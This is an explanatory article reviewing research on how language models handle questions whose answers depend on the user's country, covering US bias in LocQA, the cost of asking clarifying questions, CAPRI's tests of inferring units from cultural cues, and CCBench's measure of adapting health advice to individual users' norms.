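This has happened in a setting where it could be fatal. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a study in which researchers sent mental-health chatbots messages from a user in crisis, and most of the chatbots gave American phone numbers. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for the wrong country, according to Scienceline. Even when the researchers supplied a location, just over half of the chatbots gave the right number.

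*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test built from 44 questions that don't name a country, such as when the fiscal year starts, what kind of plug households use and how many seats the parliament has. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and kept them ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel.

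For each language, the annotators recorded the correct answer to each question in every country they covered, generally those with at least a million native speakers. Spanish has 20 such countries and Japanese has one. The 49 combinations of language and country, which the researchers call locales, give 44 × 49 = 2,156 answers. The models receive only 528 prompts, 44 questions in each of 12 languages.

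Most of the answers are laws and facts rather than social norms, so they are easy to check. The hard step is the second of the five, inferring the context, and the only cue is the language of the question. That cue is strong in Japanese, weak in Spanish, and barely useful in English, where the reply mostly reflects the model's default country.

### How LocQA measures US bias

Counting American answers would be misleading, because other countries often share them. The legal drinking age is 21 in the United States, but it is also 21 in Indonesia, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap:

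US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The observed share is how often the model's reply includes the US answer. The expected share for one question is the fraction of countries associated with the language that have the same answer as the United States.

Suppose a user asks in Japanese about the drinking age. Japan is the only country counted for Japanese, and its limit is 20 rather than the American 21, so the expected share is 0. A reply of "21" adds 1 − 0 = 1 to the US bias, and a reply of "20" adds nothing. For Indonesian, the countries are Indonesia and Malaysia, and both have a limit of 21. The expected share is 2/2 = 1, so a reply of "21" adds 1 − 1 = 0. If only one of the two countries shared the American limit, the same reply would add 0.5.

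The researchers average these results within each language and then across the 11 languages other than English. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identifies which answers a reply offers as correct. Its judgments matched people's in 92% of a sample of 80.

Across 32 models, 50% of replies included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, so the average US bias was 0.24. Scores could range from −0.26, for a model that never included the US answer, to 0.74, for one that always did. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42, and Falcon 3 scored lowest, at about 0. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

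Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers into types:

| | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the local answer plus an unneeded US one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the phone code, the model gives +82 for Korea but also +1 for the US |
| Selection: one of several valid answers, the one the US shares | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gives 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain |
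| Erasure: the US answer in place of the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gives the date of the US Constitution |
| Framing: an explicit comparison with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it compares Spanish with English |

Most of the remaining US answers were coincidental matches, like the Indonesian drinking age. Intrusion and erasure together make up 24% of replies, equal to the difference between 50% and 26%. Nearly three-quarters of that 24% is intrusion, where the user still got the right local answer. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that models answer half of all foreign questions as if the user lived in the United States.

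The name "US bias" is also slightly too narrow. Nine of the questions are about language itself, such as what the first letter of the alphabet is, and their "US answer" is just the English one. A model that answers "A" when asked in Hebrew has probably been influenced by English in general.

### Which countries lose out within a language

A model can avoid American answers and still favour one Spanish-speaking country over another. For this, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate a regional bias for each country, which is a ratio:

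regional bias = country's share of the model's matching answers / its expected share

The expected share is what the country would get if the model picked a country at random for each question. An answer that is right in several countries counts for all of them. A ratio of 1 is neutral, meaning the country gets exactly its expected share. As an invented example, suppose Brazil and Portugal never share an answer, and a model gives Brazil's answer 30 times and Portugal's 10 times. Brazil's ratio is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 and Portugal's is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

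In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. In English, even Australia scored below 1.

Countries with more speakers tend to have slightly higher ratios. A country with ten times as many speakers has a ratio 0.19 higher on average, and population explains about 41% of the variation between countries.

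Whether this is unfair depends on whether the model should treat countries or speakers equally. LocQA's neutral point gives every country equal weight, so Honduras should appear as often as Mexico. But a Spanish speaker picked at random is much more likely to be Mexican than Honduran, so a model that has to guess will be right more often if it guesses Mexico. Measured per speaker, the flat relationship gives small countries more than their share. A Honduran who receives the Mexican answer still gets an answer for the wrong country, which is an argument against guessing at all.

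### Why chatbots show more US bias than the models underneath

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot by training it further on requests and good replies. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters before and after this step. They gave both versions the same three worked examples, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so that the base models would answer briefly.

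In every model family, the tuned version had more US bias. The researchers call this a "Cultural Alignment Tax". Regional bias tended to fall.

Both changes probably have the same cause. Tuned models list more answers per question, and the increase in listing had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. A base model asked in Korean tends to give one answer. The tuned model gives what is meant to be a more helpful answer by covering other countries too, usually including the United States. Listing also spreads the answers over more countries, which would lower regional bias, although that correlation was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

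So the "tax" is partly a side effect of hedging. The correlation with listing suggests that tuning's main effect wasn't to make models replace local answers with American ones more often, which would be more worrying.

### How much does naming the country help?

When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered "orange". When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use this example to introduce the explicit–implicit gap, which they measure as follows:

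gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language with no country named

For Turkish, the explicit version puts "I live in Turkey" before an English question. The implicit version is the same question in Turkish without that sentence. Each question has a local option and an American one, such as two first names, and the local option is correct.

For most of the seven models, the gap was above 10 percentage points. It was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Because the formula changes the language as well as the country information, poor Bengali may account for some of that gap. But the models could often give the local answer. In the researchers' experiments on Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised the share of correct choices between two cities from 43% to 100%.

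A single local word often had much the same effect. When Veselovsky and colleagues put the name of a local dish, currency, city or object before the question, the gap shrank greatly. Real conversations often contain such cues, and the CAPRI benchmark tests whether models use them.

Naming the country had a cost in creative writing. Most models' stories became more alike and more stereotypical.

Like the TaarofBench prompts that didn't mention Iran, some questions give no real hint of the country. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, requests such as "I need recommendations for reliable mobile carriers." The replies fitted the user's country about 10% of the time when the models received only the request, and 99.7% of the time when they were also given the country. Because the requests alone lacked that information, the gap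 isn't a failing of the models. But the models rarely guessed the right country, and in most replies they assumed the United States or another Western country.

In Veselovsky and colleagues' test, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when no country was given. Declining is reasonable when someone asks in English which of two names is more likely "here", but it earns no credit on a test that requires a local answer.

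### Assuming, listing or asking

If a model can't know which country a question is about, it can assume one, list the answers for several, or ask. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) examined which of these approaches seven models, including GPT-5.4, take. They prompted the models in English and Mandarin Chinese on 60 legal and administrative topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". A bilingual annotator then recorded which country each reply assumed.

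With no further instructions, the four American models assumed the United States in 29% of their English replies. Another 35% covered several countries, and 35% gave a general answer. When the researchers told all seven models to give only their best answer, 74.5% of English replies assumed the United States and 53.3% of Chinese replies assumed China. A developer who asks for short, direct answers may therefore cause a model to assume a country when it otherwise would not.

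In Chinese, the American models assumed the United States in about 1% of replies or fewer. This fits LocQA's finding that, outside English, the American answer more often appears alongside the local one than replaces it. But the language of a question doesn't reliably show where the person lives. Someone in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese needs the German rules, and a model that assumed China would give the wrong ones even though it showed no US bias.

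The best choice depends on what a mistake would cost. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model is 70% sure of the user's country, and a short list would include the right country 90% of the time. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, L the cost of reading a list, and A the cost of having to answer a question first. The expected costs are:

- assuming: 0.3 × W
- listing: L + 0.1 × W
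- asking: A

| Illustration | W | L | A | Assume | List | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a stop sign | 1 | 1 | 2 | **0.3** | 1.1 | 2 |
| Emergency number | 100 | 1 | 20 | 30 | **11** | 20 |
| Parental leave | 40 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 9 | **2** |

The model doesn't need to ask which country the user means before giving the shape of a stop sign, since most countries use the same one and little depends on it. A wrong emergency number could be disastrous, but so could a delay, so the model should list the numbers for several countries, which the user can read in seconds. The rules on parental leave take longer to explain for each country, and the user is probably not in a hurry, so the model should ask.

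*Value of Information* (2026) and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) propose assistants that follow this logic. The assistant asks only if the expected benefit of knowing the answer is greater than the loss from asking. In the parental leave example, the best reply without asking has a loss of 9. Knowing the country avoids that loss and asking adds only 2, so the assistant asks. For the emergency number, knowing the country would avoid a loss of 11 but asking would add 20, so it answers without asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people reason similarly, asking for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do if they knew more.

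The illustration leaves out a simple improvement, which is to state which country the model is assuming. If the model answers "In the United States, it's 911" instead of "It's 911", a user in Poland can immediately see the problem. The few extra words make a wrong guess less harmful. Wang and Suresh recommend that models either ask for the location or state which country an answer applies to.

OpenAI's guidance is similar but leans towards answering. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user, and to ask when appropriate. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a more detailed rule, under which the model should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling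 the request" and mention what further information would help.

There is a good reason not to make models ask all the time, which is that they tend to overdo it. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user who knew which meaning was intended. These are the averages per conversation:

| GPT-5.4 | No instruction | Told to clarify |
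|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 |
| Length of conversation | 1.90 | 4.20 |

Asking prevented about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but conversations became more than twice as long and the final answers were slightly less accurate (60%, down from 63%). A more carefully written prompt, which told the model when a question was worthwhile, reduced wrong assumptions to 0.68 and kept conversations at 2.10. The ambiguity in these questions often had nothing to do with countries. "Which country are you in?" is an easier question to get right than most, so the cost of asking may be lower for LocQA's questions. (Assistants that carry out tasks over many turns face the same choice repeatedly.)

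### What LocQA's scores reward

LocQA scores these strategies in ways that don't always match their usefulness. Suppose someone asks in Japanese for the international phone code, which is +81 for Japan and +1 for the United States:

| Reply | Adds to US bias |
|---|---|
| +81 | 0 |
| +81 for Japan, +1 for the United States | 1 |
| +1 | 1 |
| "Which country do you mean?" | 0 |

The second and third replies get the same overall score, even though the second would help almost anyone who asked and the third would mislead most of them. The separate breakdown into intrusion and erasure distinguishes them, so it is more informative than the overall score.

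Complete lists score even worse in Spanish. LocQA includes the United States among its 20 countries for Spanish because so many Spanish speakers live there. A model that correctly listed the date of the constitution in all 20 would have to include the American one, which would add 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 to its US bias even though the reply contained no mistakes. The same list would push its regional bias towards neutral.

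Replying with a question about which country is meant lowers the US bias score, sometimes too much. In the Indonesian drinking-age example the expected share is 1, so such a reply adds 0 − 1 = −1. A model that replied this way every time would score −0.26, as if it were biased against the United States. A model that always refused or changed the subject would get the same score. Regional bias excludes all such replies.

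This affects the results, since 18.2% of replies contained no answer that the judge could count. The rate ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave countable answers more often also showed more US bias (a correlation of 0.80). The ranking of models stayed similar when Mor-Lan and colleagues left out the replies without an answer (a rank correlation of 0.81), but a low bias score alone doesn't show that a model knows local answers or asks sensible questions.

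Including the US answer is an error when it replaces the local one or when the reply doesn't say which country it applies to. It is unhelpful but not wrong when someone asks in Hebrew how many seats the parliament has and the reply adds the size of the US Congress. In a labelled list of emergency numbers, the US number may be what a traveller needs. It is still worth measuring how often models add the US answer, because a model that always picks the United States as its second example treats other countries as less relevant, even when each reply is correct.

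Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, use a marking rule closer to this. Their LLM judge fails replies that apply American laws, institutions or norms when the question names no country, unless the reply clearly labels its answer as American. They used real English questions that people had asked chatbots, and about 9% of the replies from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed. Letting the models search the web didn't lower the rate overall. The 9% isn't comparable with LocQA's 50%, since many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere.

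## Inferring a user's background and using it: CAPRI

A chatbot user who gives his name as Antoine and his phone number as 06 12 34 56 78 is probably French, so he will expect temperatures in Celsius and prices in euros. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a dataset for testing whether models use such cues.

CAPRI contains 4,992 short English conversations between a chatbot and users from ten countries, each about an image. In one task, a model names the user's country. In the other, it answers the user's last question, such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?", and earns credit if the unit suits that country, even if it misreads the thermometer.

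The two tasks test the second of the five steps, inferring the context, separately from how the model then uses that context. LocQA can't separate these because its only clue to the context is the language of the question.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the conversations with two blanks in each, and then filled the blanks with details typical of each country:

| Cue | United States | China | France |
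|---|---|---|---|
| Name | James | Zhang Wei | Antoine |
| Phone number | (302) 555-0182 | 138-1234-5678 | 06 12 34 56 78 |
| News source | The New York Times | People's Daily | Le Monde |
| Power supply | 120 V, 60 Hz | 220 V, 50 Hz | 230 V, 50 Hz |

The context has six versions. One has no cues, and another has neutral phrases in place of the cues. Three contain one or both cues. In the last, the user says "I am from France."

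### The reasoning behind the test

CAPRI is inspired by the Rational Speech Act framework, which models a conversation as two people reasoning about each other. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains the framework with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick one of them and may use only one word.

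A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a 50% chance of being the one meant. A pragmatic speaker anticipates this and prefers words that lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so a speaker who chooses words in proportion to how well they work will say "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so the speaker uses them equally often.

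A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" reasons backwards from this:

P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%

The speaker probably means the square, because someone who meant the circle would usually have said so.

The calculation assumes that both people understand the words in the same way, but people from different cultures may not. In *Communicate to Play*, White, Pandey and Pan (2024) adapted the framework for Codenames, a game in which one player gives a clue and a partner guesses which words it refers to. Their program has a model of a typical guesser from each of several cultures. It finds the model that best predicts the partner's guesses, then chooses clues for that culture.

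In CAPRI, the listener is the user and the clue is the chatbot's answer. An ideal chatbot wouldn't have to settle on one culture. It would average over the possible backgrounds:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | background) × P

The sum covers every background the user might have. Miao and colleagues describe the framework as an inspiration for CAPRI, which doesn't implement it exactly.

Suppose a user asks for a temperature after giving his name as James, and then adds an American phone number. With made-up probabilities, the chatbot's beliefs might look like this:

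| Background | After the name | After the phone number | Chance that a person from there expects Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| France | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After the name, the probability that Fahrenheit is right is 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.51. After the phone number, it is 0.96 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.94.

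The formula also shows that the chatbot often doesn't need to know the country. If it can't tell whether a user is French or Chinese, it should still answer in Celsius. For everything except prices, a chatbot that reasoned this way should choose the right unit at least as often as it names the right country.

### Models name the country and then use the wrong unit

Miao and colleagues tested seven models that accept images from Meta, Alibaba and Google, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive commercial one. A single cue raised the models' accuracy at naming the country from near zero to about 80%, but their choice of units improved far more slowly.

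The models' defaults are also inconsistent with each other. When a conversation had no cues, models tended to name the United States as the user's country but answer in metric units. If both answers came from one belief about the user, a model that assumed the user was American would give the temperature in Fahrenheit.

Miao and colleagues checked whether word frequency in a large collection of web text could explain the models' defaults. Metric units make up about 60% of mentions for distance and temperature, but the two systems are about equally common for size, and imperial units make up about 70% for speed. Word frequency therefore doesn't explain a general preference for metric. It better explains why models default to dollars for prices, as Gemini did every time. "USD" appears 113 million times in the collection, about twice as often as all the other currencies in the test combined.

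These defaults make an average score hard to interpret. CAPRI has five kinds of measurement question (distance, speed, size, temperature and price). Miao and colleagues leave out distance and size for the United Kingdom, which mixes metric and imperial units, so there are 48 combinations of country and question. A model that ignored the conversation and always used metric units and dollars would be right for 34 of them, or 71%.

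So unit scores may rise slowly partly because they have less room to rise than country scores, which start near zero. Such a model gets 14 combinations wrong: the nine prices outside the United States, the four other American questions, and British speeds, which are in miles per hour. Scoring only those 14 would make it much clearer whether a model was using the cues.

Prices do provide evidence that the problem is real and that language affects it. Miao and colleagues translated the price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to Qwen3-VL 32B, one of Alibaba's models. Although the language alone made the country easy to infer, the model still answered in dollars 29% of the time without cues and 5% with both cues. The gap between the two tasks was much smaller than in English, which resembles the improvement Persian prompts produced on TaarofBench.

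### Asking the model to think about the user first

The larger models closed most of the gap when instructed to reason step by step about the user's background before answering. Letting them reason without that instruction helped much less.

To see why, Miao and colleagues sorted the models' written reasoning into four levels. At the lowest level, the model ignored the cues. At the second, it mentioned a cue but drew no conclusion from it, for example by noting that the user had Hancom Office without connecting this Korean software to Korea. At the third, it inferred a country, and at the fourth, it used the country to choose the unit.

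Without the instruction, Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, reached the highest level in 16% of cases and the one below in 20%. In the other 64%, it never linked a cue to a country. With the instruction, it reached the highest level in 37% of cases and the one below in 41%. Even with the instruction, the smallest Gemma model reached the highest level in only 3% of cases, compared with 93% for the largest.

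A simple program did the sorting crudely, by searching the text for connecting words such as "so" and "therefore". Miao and colleagues read ten cases that it had placed just below the top level and found that nine did use the country to choose the unit.

Even so, the 64% suggests a different explanation for the failure from the one in the paper's title. The two tasks use separate prompts, so a model that can name the country when asked may not infer it at all when reading a thermometer, rather than inferring it and failing to apply it. That would also explain why one extra instruction helps so much, and it would make the problem easier to fix, since a developer can add the instruction to every conversation.

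### What the prompts give away

CAPRI's conversations hint at the user's country without naming it, but the prompt for answering the user's question tells the model to adapt: "Your answer should be customized to the user's preference and cultural background." The model therefore has to infer which culture applies, but it doesn't have to notice that culture matters, which is the first of the five steps.

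The instruction to adapt to the user makes the failures more striking, because models used the wrong units despite it. But the successes are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody adds that instruction. Running the test without it would show how often models adapt unprompted.

CAPRI's prompt also requires a single number and unit, with a best guess if anything is unclear, so a model can't give both units or ask the user. A real assistant could write "20 °C (68 °F)" and satisfy nearly everyone. For temperature or distance, that adds a few characters and is often better than guessing the user's nationality from a name.

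Some cues also nearly give away the answer. In one conversation about two cats on a patio, an American user says it feels like at least 75 °F, and a French user says 25 °C. Each then asks how far apart the cats are. A model can choose feet or metres by matching the user's system of measurement, without inferring a country. This is sensible, but it is easier than working from a name, so a test of cultural inference should report results for the two kinds of cue separately.

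### How well people do on CAPRI

Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in the relevant countries to take the chatbot's role. Each person saw conversations with both cues, mostly from their own country, with some American ones as a control. They chose the right unit in 91.2% of the conversations from their own country and 75.0% of the American ones.

The 91.2% doesn't show much about the cues. A French annotator who ignored the conversation and wrote "°C" out of habit would get every French temperature question right. Only the American conversations required annotators outside the United States to set aside their own habits, and their results varied widely. British annotators used Fahrenheit in one of five American temperature questions, and Israeli annotators answered one of ten control questions correctly.

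The control score is also generous. Miao and colleagues reasonably removed annotators who pasted in nonsense, but they also removed people who got most answers wrong or used only the units of the country where they now live. Sticking to familiar units regardless of the cues is the same mistake CAPRI tests for in models. These exclusions removed roughly a third of the answers and left only 42 of 139 for Israel.

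Before starting, the annotators answered questions such as which country LeBron James comes from, to get them thinking about nationality. The instructions also told them, in red, to adapt their answers to the user's background. The cues are probably clear enough for an attentive person, but the human figures don't show how often people would adapt without being reminded.

### When does evening begin?

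CAPRI also includes questions with no correct answer. A model might have to say whether a clock shows afternoon or evening, or whether a basket contains "some" eggs or is "half" full of them. Miao and colleagues measured how often the answer changed when they added cues to a neutral conversation. They treated a country as close to the model's default if its cues changed few answers.

The models changed few of their answers. With both cues present, Gemini changed 7.9% of its answers on average, and Qwen3-VL 32B changed 5.6%. When the user stated a country outright, Qwen changed 2.6%. Its answers changed least for China and Israel (1.5% each) and most for the United States (3.8%). These differences could easily be noise, because the margin of error for a single country is about 4.3 percentage points, though they would fit a model from a Chinese company.

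A model can change its answer without adapting to the user's culture. Miao and colleagues looked at Gemini's answers for ten clock images and found that adding the first cue changed an "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The model was apparently reacting to the presence of a name or a brand, regardless of country. In another case, Gemini said that a basket held "some" eggs, switched to "half" when the user was called Lucas and mentioned samba, and returned to "some" when the user said "I am from Brazil." Without data on how Brazilians describe a basket of eggs, there is no way to tell which answer is better adapted.

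### Failing to act on known information

Small models show a similar gap when they have to learn norms from conversation. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had models of 2 to 8 billion parameters talk to a simulated person from one of five countries. After each conversation, the model wrote down the norms it had inferred, and it could consult these notes the next time. An LLM judge scored its behaviour from −1 (breaking a norm) to 1 (following the norms).

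Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the smaller and larger models wrote notes that were about equally close to the real norms. Liu and colleagues conclude that the differences in behaviour come from how well models use norms, and call this an "inference-execution gap". The Gemma scores fit this explanation, with 0.34 for the larger model and 0.16 for the smaller one, but the Qwen scores don't, with 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the 4-billion one. The comparison of notes is also imprecise because it relies on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, which could rate "offer your right hand" and "offer your left hand" as nearly the same.

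The best evidence that models fail to use what they know comes from a test of memory. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, took 1,000 personal preferences and tested each one twice. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. The first test asks directly whether the user has any allergies. The second asks for something the allergy should affect, such as a recommendation for a Thai dish. The utilisation rate is the share of remembered preferences that the model also acts on:

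utilisation rate = passed both tests / passed the memory test

In the hardest version for a reader, users never stated the preference, and the model had to infer it from their behaviour. These are the results for four models that had the whole conversation history in front of them:

| | Remembered the preference | Acted on it, if remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 80.9% | 52.2% |
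| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.3% | 16.8% |

Claude and Gemini recovered about four-fifths of the preferences but often didn't use them. Similarly, CAPRI's models could identify about four-fifths of the countries from one cue. The gap between inferring something about a user and using it therefore isn't specific to culture.

Feng and colleagues also account for suitable answers that a model gives by accident, which CAPRI does not. They compare each reply with one the same model wrote without any history, and count a success only if the history made the reply better suited to the user. If CAPRI scored replies this way, a model would get no credit for answering a French user in Celsius when it would have used Celsius anyway.

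How the system presents the information strongly affects whether the model acts on it. Averaged over all versions of the test, GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of what it remembered when it had the full history. That rose to 54.6% with Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from past conversations and supplies the relevant ones. A short note that the user has a peanut allergy is presumably harder to overlook than a passing remark in an old email, just as "I am from France" is harder to overlook than a phone number.

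Such notes help only if the inference behind them is right. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), the source of Feng and colleagues' preferences, found that models infer preferences more accurately when the preferences match a stereotype (48.9%) than when they contradict one (33.0%). Models were also least likely to act on preferences about health and therapy, even when they remembered them about as well as the others.

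## Users who keep or reject their culture's norms: CCBench

CAPRI can mark Celsius as correct for a French user because almost everyone in France uses it. People who share a culture differ far more over many other customs. Suppose a user has told an assistant that she cooks for her family on Ramadan evenings but doesn't fast herself. If she asks when to take a new tablet and the assistant moves the dose to after sunset, it has identified her background correctly but given advice meant for someone who fasts. A model that applies a group's norm to every member is stereotyping. To adapt to a user, it must also work out whether that person keeps the norm.

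People seem to see this variety most clearly in their own culture. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) showed 200 people from five countries a set of situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a diner in India would rather start while the food is hot than wait for the host. Participants agreed least when the situation was set in their own country.

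*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of a culture's norms a particular user keeps. In its dataset, CCBench-Health, a model is given a user's past conversations and must answer a health question in a way that suits that user.

### How CCBench builds its users

The researchers took norms from health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and linked each norm to one or more values. They then invented 60 users (personas), ten for each culture, and chose at random whether each persona holds each value (+1) or not (−1). A norm's score for a persona is the average of these numbers across the values linked to the norm. The persona follows the norm if the score is positive, avoids it if negative, and is neutral if zero.

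For example, take an Afghan persona who holds the value of religious adherence but not that of collectivism and family duty:

| Norm | Values behind it | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats halal food | Religious adherence | +1 | Follow |
| Judges health by the ability to perform family duties | Collectivism and family duty | −1 | Avoid |
| Lets a husband or father make medical decisions | Both | 0 | Neutral |

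This produces users who keep some customs and reject others, but it also links customs that real people may follow separately. Five of the Chinese norms depend only on a value called holism and balance, so every Chinese persona who wants warm drinks when ill also avoids appointments on dates containing the number 4.

GPT-5.2 wrote 18 conversations between each persona and an assistant. Fifteen start from requests that real people had sent to chatbots, and three from health or lifestyle topics. The personas never name their country or religion, though they may say "Namaste" or mention that they eat halal food. Communication habits appear only in a persona's style, such as saying "yes" to show that they are listening, but practices come up directly. The culture is therefore implicit, but the model can often read about the custom itself in the conversation and then only has to remember and use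 it.

Each persona then asks the same 52 questions from real health forums, so a model gives 60 × 52 = 3,120 answers. For every norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation that the answer should meet. If the user fasts during Ramadan, the recommendation might be to schedule medicine after sunset. The follow rate is how often answers meet the recommendations for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is how often they meet those for norms the persona avoids. Neutral norms don't count toward either rate.

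### GPT-5.2's scores, with and without the conversations

| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.065 |
| The past conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
| A list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

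score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid)

With the conversations, this is 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.115, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a model can't get a good score by pleasing only one kind of user. (Varadarajan and colleagues print 0.036 for the first row, but its two rates give 0.065.)

A higher score still doesn't prove that a model adapts to the user. Suppose that mentioning a custom always satisfied users who keep it, and leaving it out always satisfied those who don't. A program that ignored the user and tossed a coin to decide whether to mention each custom would then score 50% on both rates and 0.50 overall, well above any model in the study.

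The researchers call the avoid rate "stereotype resistance", but the first row of the table shows that GPT-5.2 reached 47.3% when it knew nothing about the user and had no stereotype to resist. Ordinary advice to take a tablet at the usual times already suits a user who doesn't fast. The conversations added 4.4 points to the avoid rate and 3.0 to the follow rate, so GPT-5.2 adapted slightly, and by similar amounts, to both kinds of norm. Nearly all of the large difference between the two rates existed before it had read anything about the user.

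This also explains the paper's finding that models serve personas worse the more of their culture's norms those personas keep. At GPT-5.2's average rates, a persona who rejected every norm would get a suitable answer 51.7% of the time, and one who kept every norm would get one 6.5% of the time. Personas who kept only some norms would fall in between. The decline can therefore occur even if a model treats traditional users the same as everyone else.

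### Do models resist non-Western customs?

Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the low follow rates to a Western default, which they describe as an inherent resistance to adopting non-Western norms. They recognise that the avoid rates are high mainly because ordinary answers contain few cultural details. The evidence for resistance is weaker than the evidence for this second explanation.

Models' failure to infer what the user wants from the conversations accounts for some of the shortfall, but it can't explain most of it. Listing the norms outright raised GPT-5.2's follow rate from 6.5% to 22.2%. That gain of 15.7 points closed only about a sixth of the 93.5-point gap to 100%.

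A more likely cause is that each answer has to cover too many norms. The average Afghan persona follows or avoids 6.8 norms and the average Chinese persona 15.7, and a perfect answer would meet a recommendation for each. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms. Even so, it is hard to see how a useful reply about a skin problem could also deal with unlucky dates, caring for relatives and reluctance to consent to an autopsy. The researchers also instructed the judge to lean towards failing an answer in ambiguous cases. A good doctor might score badly under these rules, and the paper gives no human score for comparison.

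None of the six cultures is Western, so the test also can't show whether models would accommodate the customs of, say, German patients any better. Borah and colleagues included Western countries when they asked models to choose between a custom and a personal preference. The models chose the custom more often in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones. A general resistance to non-Western norms would produce the opposite pattern, though most of these models were small, and advising a dinner guest isn't the same as advising a patient.

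Listing the norms lowered the avoid rate of some models. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 38.2% with the question alone to 27.7% with the list, and the rate for Meta's 90-billion-parameter Llama fell from 39.7% to 25.5%. Perhaps these models gave unwanted advice about customs on the list, even though the list showed that the user rejects them.

### GPT-5.2 as author, judge and test-taker

GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations, helped select the questions, wrote the recommendations and judged the answers, and it was also one of the models tested. It may recognise its own cues more easily, or score answers higher when they are phrased as it would phrase them. It got the highest combined score with the conversations, but with the norms listed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher, at 0.318 to GPT-5.2's 0.309.

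The judging is also imprecise. On 50 answers, GPT-5.2 agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but with this much disagreement, a consistent bias could easily exceed the three or four points that the conversations added.

The conversations may be easier to interpret than real ones. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of ways to signal a user's background, cites research showing that language models overuse racial markers and culturally coded language when they write personas. If GPT-5.2 exaggerated in the same way, models would find real users' customs harder to spot.

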